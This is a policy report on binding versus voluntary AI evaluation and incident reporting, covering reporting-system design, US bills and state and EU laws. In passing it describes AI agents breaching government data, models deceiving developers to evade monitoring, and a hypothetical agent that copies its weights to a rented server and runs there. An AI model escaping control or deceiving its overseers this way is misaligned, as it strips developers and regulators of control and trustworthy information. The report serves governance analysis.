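# Binding authority and voluntary consensus in shared AI evaluation and incident reporting

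## What do shared evaluation and reporting bodies do, and when is their authority binding?

Companies, government agencies and states look for the dangers of AI systems mainly by testing models and collecting reports of what has gone wrong. A shared body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which several of them do one or both together. Some shared bodies can order their members to hand over a model or a report, while others need the members' agreement each time. People in AI governance still disagree about which kind brings in fuller and more trustworthy safety information, and events in 2026 made the question more pressing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into government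 data and outside repositories and leaked user information, and that calls for better testing and reporting followed.

### Testing models and collecting reports

An evaluation is an empirical assessment of a model's capabilities, safety and risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists among the usual methods red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and benchmarking against a fixed set of tasks. An outside party that does this before a model's release is carrying out a pre-deployment evaluation. The work takes computing power, test data, staff and access to the model, and few organisations have all of these, which is one reason to share the work. In 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom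 led it, while Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili.

Another reason for a shared body is independence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control the data, logs and model access that testers need. Kalkar and colleagues argue that these companies therefore largely dictate who does the testing, what testers assess, who pays and what the public sees. A shared body can take some of those choices away from the company being tested.

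The other function is incident reporting. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents too. In assessing incident reporting, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks for an official channel, a formal obligation to report, explicit coverage of near misses, arrangements for passing information on, and published records of incidents that officials received or handled.

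*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build products on a model, so no single company sees them all. This is the case for sharing incident information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the European Union and nineteen states that host no frontier developer, and found that every reporting duty requires one actor to report on what that actor controls. None of the twenty jurisdictions makes anyone responsible for reporting a failure that becomes visible only across several companies' models. Adding more reporting channels does not solve this by itself. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim note, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting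 requirements, some of them duplicates, and the results are hard to combine.

### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared established incident reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and described seven dimensions of a reporting system's design.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
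| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards (flaws in a system), situations (flaws exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous |
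| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Enforcement is one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, so calling a system "mandatory" leaves most of its design undescribed. A duty to report binds the member, but the body's power over its members depends on who receives the report and what that recipient may do next. Whether those who report receive confidentiality, immunity or reduced liability is a separate matter. The law can require a company to report to an agency that has no power to punish it. A company can also report voluntarily to a regulator that may then fine it, but Wei and Heim expect this arrangement to fail because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reporting. They found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability.

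### From asking to stopping

A shared body may hold some or all of six powers. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Request. The body asks for a report or for access to a model, and the developer may decline. Kalkar and colleagues find that independent evaluation of frontier models still rests largely on this kind of goodwill.
2. Require. A rule obliges the member to report or to undergo a test. Illinois, for example, will oblige large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, whereas California's new scheme for designating evaluators obliges no developer to use one.
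3. Inspect. The body's own staff examine models, logs and records, so they need not rely on what the member chooses to hand over.
4. Publish. The body releases its findings without the member's consent.
5. Fine. The body imposes a financial penalty for a breach.
6. Stop. The body blocks a release, suspends an activity or withdraws a licence.

The order is only approximate, since a damning publication can cost a company more than a small fine.

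Binding authority is the power to require a member to act, with a consequence the member cannot avoid by declining. A requirement without such a consequence is not binding, however firmly it is worded. Schwab and colleagues coded the language of each provision separately from the legal force of the document containing it, and found that most of the 94 provisions worded as "must" appear in documents that are not legally binding. Of the 31 AI-specific bodies in their sample, four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. The alternative to binding authority is consensus coordination, joint action that each member must agree to and may leave without legal penalty.

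### Where authority comes from, and whom it binds

Statute is the most familiar source of binding authority, but a contract can also bind a developer for a single evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes terms that would give outside evaluators the same access as a developer's senior staff who do comparable risk work, along with legal protection and safeguards for their independence. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict what evaluators can see halfway through a review. But the developer can refuse to sign, and the obligation lasts only as long as the contract.

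Conditions of market access can bind companies without any new law. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that is not formally law, but an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that a licensed institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. Similarly, an interviewee in Japan said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure reaches them through bidding and procurement. Legal form therefore doesn't fully show how much choice a member has.

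Pressure from peers and the public is the weakest source of authority. In September 2026, two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators a place inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues attribute these promises to public and political pressure. A company that breaks such a promise may lose standing, but it faces no penalty that would make the promise binding in the sense above unless the promise also appears in a contract or a rule.

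A shared body's authority can cover public institutions and states as well as companies. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, has issued a resolution on AI with a full reporting chain, so the duties fall on public institutions. Wei and Heim report that the International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national incident reporting system before it can join the agency's international one.

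### How a body decides, and what its decisions can do

A body may decide by consensus, by majority vote or by the judgement of one director, and any of these methods can produce binding or nonbinding decisions. European Union governments must agree unanimously to pass a directive on taxation. The directive then binds all of them, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that persistently fails to carry it out. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, settles its findings centrally and needs no airline's consent to them, but it has no regulatory authority and can only recommend changes.

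Who does the work can matter as much as who votes, but it can't be inferred from a body's decision rule or the binding force of its decisions. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten member institutes in the international network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but was not documented as running a model. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over design (what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and model access). An institute may have an equal say in a consensus but be unable to repeat the test it helped write.

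### Completeness as a product of four shares

Completeness is the share of all relevant incidents that reaches the shared body. An incident has to pass four filters on the way, and multiplying the shares that pass gives the result:

completeness = share of developers covered × share of incidents noticed × share that meets the reporting threshold × share submitted

Each share applies to what the previous filter let through.

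Low coverage can weaken a voluntary scheme. Wei and Heim cite a count in which only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part in a confidential scheme for reporting close calls. The share of companies that join is only a rough measure of coverage. A more exact measure is the share of incidents that occur at those companies, which will be higher if the largest companies join. Laws can also limit coverage by setting thresholds, such as the computing power behind a model or its number of users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call such thresholds imperfect but necessary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

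Noticing an incident depends on monitoring. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. A company that relied only on its monitors might have missed more than a third of these incidents, and the figures exclude any that went unnoticed.

The reporting threshold is the legal or agreed definition of which incidents members must report. One hospital study in Wei and Heim's review found that fewer than 1% of safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. A rule that covered only major harm would exclude more than 99% of those incidents. Submission is the last filter, where people and companies hold back reports because they fear liability or find the law unclear.

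An invented example shows how the filters interact. Suppose 1,000 relevant incidents occur in a year, spread evenly across developers. A legal duty applies to every developer but covers a narrow range of incidents, while a voluntary scheme applies to 60% of developers and covers a broad range.

| Filter | Legal duty, narrow threshold | Voluntary scheme, broad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 1 (1,000 incidents left) | 0.6 (600 left) |
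| Incidents noticed | 0.5 (500 left) | 0.5 (300 left) |
| Meets threshold | 0.1 (50 left) | 0.8 (240 left) |
| Submitted | 0.9 (45 left) | 0.4 (96 left) |
| Completeness | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The voluntary scheme collects about twice as many reports as the duty, even though its members submit fewer than half of the incidents that qualify. This is because the duty has a narrower reporting threshold. With the broad threshold, the duty would capture 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of incidents. Even a threshold that admitted 22% of noticed incidents would put the duty slightly ahead. The voluntary scheme would also lose its lead if membership fell below about 28% of developers. Neither can capture more than 50% of incidents unless developers notice more of the incidents on their own systems.

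The ranking also depends on which incidents count as relevant. If the narrow threshold covers exactly the most serious 100 of the 1,000 incidents, and the other rates stay the same, the duty brings in reports of 45 of those 100 and the voluntary scheme 12. Someone who cares mainly about disasters could reasonably prefer a different system from someone who wants to learn from small failures.

### Reliability, and why a count measures neither

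A report or evaluation is reliable to the extent that it is accurate, timely and comparable with others. A body could receive reports of every incident and still learn little if they came late or used the same words for different things. For example, Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes an incident's end date without defining it, so one company may enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. The reliability of an evaluation depends heavily on how much access and time the evaluators have. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers that limited what evaluators could see and demanded very short turnarounds. They also hold that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions tested, so an accurate evaluation can go out of date with the next update.

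The number of reports is the easiest figure to publish, but it measures neither the completeness nor the reliability of reporting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on media coverage, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that such a count mixes three things: how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how readily people observe and report harm. Completeness is the share of incidents that are reported, so measuring it also requires the total number of incidents. Ninety-six reports would be 9.6% of 1,000 incidents but 48% of 200. The count doesn't measure reliability because a vague report adds as much to the total as a precise one.

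Abraham and colleagues could check the problem against better data for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly with the mandatory collision reports (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Allowing for delays of up to six months in press coverage did not produce a statistically significant match. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents from outside California.

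Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly incident count stayed flat while incidents per million miles trended downward, although the decline was too uncertain to rule out no change. Most uses of AI have no usage record comparable to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

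## Who argues for binding authority, who for consensus, and on what reasoning?

Nobody can yet measure completeness for most AI systems, so people who disagree about how to raise it argue mainly from incentives and the history of older industries. In the United States, this disagreement led to an executive order, several bills and company proposals in 2026. Many of these texts cover both incident reporting and the power to hold back a dangerous model, but an argument for one doesn't always support the other.

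### The case for binding authority

Until recently Anthropic supported transparency laws and little more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the gravest risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois, reasoning that disclosure would provide evidence for better-targeted rules later. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists. He cites above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view proved frontier models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

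He wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, and compares AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to report incidents in the four areas promptly.

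Amodei gives incident reporting a single line. His argument that some models are too dangerous to release without permission supports a power to stop them, but it doesn't show that companies under a legal duty will disclose more. The companion document, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), comes closer to showing this. It recommends making concealment more expensive through penalties for failing to report, which would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Companies would also need anonymous internal channels for staff concerns and could not retaliate against employees who go to the authorities, so concealment would be harder to keep up.

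Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework would exempt small rivals, because a developer of very large models falls under it only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. But a company growing towards those thresholds would still face costs that Anthropic can already afford.

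Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, argue for binding authority on national security grounds. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He told New Jersey 101.5 that the aim was to deploy AI safely, not to stop it (*NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before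 powerful models go public*).

The NSA would have 30 days for a review, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead with the release. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could lose its chance to set conditions on a release. MeriTalk lists no duty to report incidents among the bill's provisions, so the bill concerns the reliability of evaluations more than the completeness of incident reports.

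Supporters of binding authority can also point to free-riding as a weakness of consensus. A company that reports an incident has to pay for the investigation and face bad press and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors learn the lesson without these burdens. Each company does best if the others report and it stays silent, so all of them may stay silent even though all would gain from sharing.

The other weakness of requiring every member to agree is that each has a veto, so a rule can be no stricter than the least willing member will accept. Suppose each of ten companies has a 90% chance of accepting a new reporting rule, independently of the others. All ten would accept it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Real companies watch one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The willing companies can go ahead without the rest, but then the scheme covers fewer developers.

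Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. TechCentral quotes him as saying that without such penalties, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

### The case for consensus

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a voluntary approach. As MeriTalk describes it, the order directs agencies to set up a framework under which a developer can let the government examine a covered frontier model first, up to 30 days ahead of any other trusted partner. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government would get about as much time with a model as under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, but only if the developer agreed. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until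 the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

Amodei himself sets out much of the argument from expertise. He grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, an idea he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also grants that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The engineers who built a model usually know most about how it fails, so a reporting form they help write is more likely to collect the right information.

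Speed is a second reason to prefer voluntary agreement. Congress can take years to pass a law, whereas members of a voluntary body can change a test or a reporting form as soon as they agree on it. But a single holdout can delay agreement for a long time, and Amodei argues that because Congress is slow, legislators should begin now. A voluntary scheme is more attractive as a first step than as a substitute for law. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory once the method had been shown to work.

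The argument from trust bears most directly on incident reports. Companies may tell a partner things that they would hide from a prosecutor, which is why Wei and Heim expect the threat of fines to deter voluntary reports. Compulsion can also change how a company behaves before it reports anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make frontier developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, offers examples of how this could happen:

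- **Concealment.** The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that avoids investigating may never start the clock.
- **Minimal compliance.** A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Regulators could ask for more, but until they do, a company could satisfy the law without explaining the cause.
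- **Slow rule-making.** Officials would have 180 days to write several of the main rules and would have to consult the public first. They could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Companies also have reason to worry about how a government might use a power to stop models, and if a flaw can lead to a shutdown, they have a reason to keep it quiet. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had followed no rules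 or protocol. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could now use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient".

The same episode weakens the case for leaving the law as it is. The government had no AI licensing law in June, yet it stopped two models with a power designed mainly for physical goods. The government can therefore compel companies even without a new regulator, and a statute with clear grounds, deadlines and court review might protect them better.

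### Proposals that combine duties and agreement

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies and other organisations would have to report incidents that a regulation covers, and a voluntary channel would take reports of other incidents. A third channel would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. CSET drew on healthcare, where it found that voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. It also noted that US cybersecurity policy had moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in some fields.

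CSET wants one central framework to set minimum requirements, so that reports from different agencies and sectors use the same categories. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, look for root causes and recommend changes. CSET found no significant US bill on AI incident reporting when it wrote, but Congress now has several. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents and let members of the public report them voluntarily and confidentially. Another bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would support voluntary reports of flaws and vulnerabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

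In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a discussion draft that kept federal evaluation standards voluntary but required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* put the proposed budget of the federal centre for AI standards at $100 million a year for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and followed in July, also has binding rules for evaluation.

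Its duties increase with a developer's size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day.

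The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted records and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, who, unlike the evaluator, could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

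The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on that power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can seek a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, though they might still issue an export-control order on other grounds.

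In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte presents the bill as protection for the public and "clear rules of the road" for developers. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that it would spare start-ups. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A single national form could make reports easier to compare, but if the federal threshold proved too narrow, states could not fill the gap.

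The bill protects evaluators more than it protects developers that report incidents. Licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess. Incident reports would go through a confidential channel, but state attorneys general could choose to receive them and could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. A developer's lawyers would have to consider what else an attorney general might do with a report.

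Frontier developers disagree about the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft federal bill with a narrower blocking power than Amodei's essay might suggest. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Automated research, the fourth risk in the essay, is not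 a separate ground for blocking a model.

| Proposal | Incident reports an authority could require | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | None among the provisions MeriTalk describes | Release generally waits for the developer to carry out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model for a limited time |
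| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents | A federal judge can halt a model at the Commerce Department's request |
| CSET's hybrid system | Incidents that regulations cover | An investigation agency can recommend changes |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Anthropic's June framework allows 15 days for a report, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act does. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act lacks. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report it under the FRONTIER Act, but not under this part of Anthropic's definition. Such events may be the most useful to learn from, since they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

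None of the three bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Gottheimer and Lawler announced the American AI Security Act in September but introduced it only on 10 November, when it too went to two House committees. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November. Unpassed bills lapse when the Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

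Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

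### A company's decision to report

A simple model shows how fines, detection and reporting protection affect one company's choice. Suppose the company knows about an incident that nobody outside has noticed. Reporting it costs D, through lawsuits, lost customers and staff time, and brings a benefit B, such as advice on preventing a repeat. If the company stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability q. It then suffers a loss D′ and pays a fine F. A company that cares only about its expected costs reports if

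q(D′ + F) > D − B

The left side is the expected cost of not reporting, and the right side is the net cost of reporting. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In the starting case, D = 20, B = 2, D′ = 30, q = 0.3 and F = 1.

| Case | Expected cost of silence | Net cost of reporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 × (30 + 1) = 9.3 | 20 − 2 = 18 | Stay silent |
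| Fine rises to 31 | 0.3 × (30 + 31) = 18.3 | 18 | Report |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.6 | 0.6 × (30 + 1) = 18.6 | 18 | Report |
| Protection cuts D to 10 | 9.3 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Report |
| Protection cuts D to 10, no fine | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 8 | Report |

With the other figures unchanged, the company reports if the fine exceeds 30 or the chance of discovery exceeds about 0.58 (18 ÷ 31). It also reports, even without a fine, if protection halves the cost of reporting. So a voluntary scheme with strong protection can succeed where a legal duty with a small penalty fails.

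The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty could make the fine large enough to get the company to report. At the maximum of $1 million a day, a 31-day violation would cost $31 million. But the fine needed rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the company stays silent unless the fine exceeds $150 million, which would take more than 150 days at the maximum rate.

Protection also depends on detection. With D at 10 and no fine, the company reports only if q is above about 0.27. If q is 0.1, the company loses 3 by staying silent and 8 by reporting. Supporters of duties and of protection therefore both have reason to want inspectors, evaluators with good access and employees who can speak up safely.

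The model can also quantify free-riding. If the report would save each of four competitors $5 million and bring the reporting company $2 million, the industry would gain $22 million from a report that costs $20 million. The company counts only its own $2 million, so in the starting case it still weighs a net cost of $18 million against $9.3 million and stays silent.

The inequality assumes that the company has noticed the incident and knows that it qualifies for reporting. In practice, a larger fine might lead a company to monitor its systems less closely or interpret the reporting threshold more narrowly. The inequality also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice. A vague report avoids the fine just as a detailed one does, so the model addresses the completeness of reporting but not its reliability.

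The quantities can also affect one another. A cover-up may increase the eventual loss, and the chance of discovery grows with the number of employees who know. If few companies report, the first to do so may look unusually dangerous, but reporting could harm a company less once it became routine. Companies that deal with the same body for years may come to trust or distrust it.

Finally, the model includes only the company's costs. If a law cut D from 20 to 10 by barring lawsuits, people injured in the incident could lose some or all of that $10 million in compensation.

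## What can today's AI laws compel developers to report?

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies, and the duty for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027. As of September, no US federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

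Under each of these laws, the shared body that pools the reports is a government agency.

### Whom the American laws cover

California's law served as the model for the other two. All three cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* put only a handful of models above that threshold in 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

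The laws also define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones. A start-up could train an enormous model with investors' money while earning far less than $500 million. It would face no fine under these laws for failing to report, so its duty would lack the consequence that makes authority binding.

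New York and Illinois will also make large developers register. From 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact people, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Officials will know from the filings which large companies they should be hearing from, and Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

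### Four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
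4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four. In both, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in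 a company's share price does not count as damage.

Press summaries have described this list as broader or narrower than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies must report, but these count only if they fit one of the four categories. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described a high bar for reporting, met only by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. This omits the fourth category, which requires no injury and is the only one that can cover a near miss.

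Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, copies a model's weights to a rented server and runs there for a week, causing $200,000 in damage but no injuries. The first and third categories don't apply because nobody was injured, and the damage is far too small for the second. The event is reportable only if the model deceived its developer and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent used an unguarded connection and hid nothing, none of the three laws would require the developer to report it.

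The developer first judges whether an event qualifies. If it decides against reporting, the state has nothing to review unless a member of the public reports the incident, which all three states allow. The agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models too, but don't require it.

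Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change. Officials can learn about a danger from these summaries before anything has gone wrong.

### When the clock starts

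Under the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, even if the discovery comes months after the incident. A California State Assembly committee analysis instead describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

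The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose a monitor flags odd behaviour on 1 March. By 5 March the developer's engineers know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on 20 March they confirm it. Illinois counts from reasonable belief, so the report is due on 8 March. In California it is due on 20 March if "discovered" means reasonably believed, but on 4 April if it means confirmed.

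New York's wording is less clear than Illinois'. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company could argue that the later event governs, which would move its deadline to 23 March. The bill's sponsor reads the wording more strictly in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

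In a quick report, all three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. On their reporting forms, they also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to give a cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may amend the report when it learns more, but it isn't required to.

### The European Union's two duties

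Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

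- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers much smaller events than the American ones. A single death can qualify even if nobody lost control of a model, and so can unlawful discrimination. But it leaves out most near misses, because a serious incident must have led to one of these harms.

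The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." Companies that sign it should send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other kinds of serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside server. A company that signed the Code should therefore report the agent on the rented server within five days, even though American law might not require a report.

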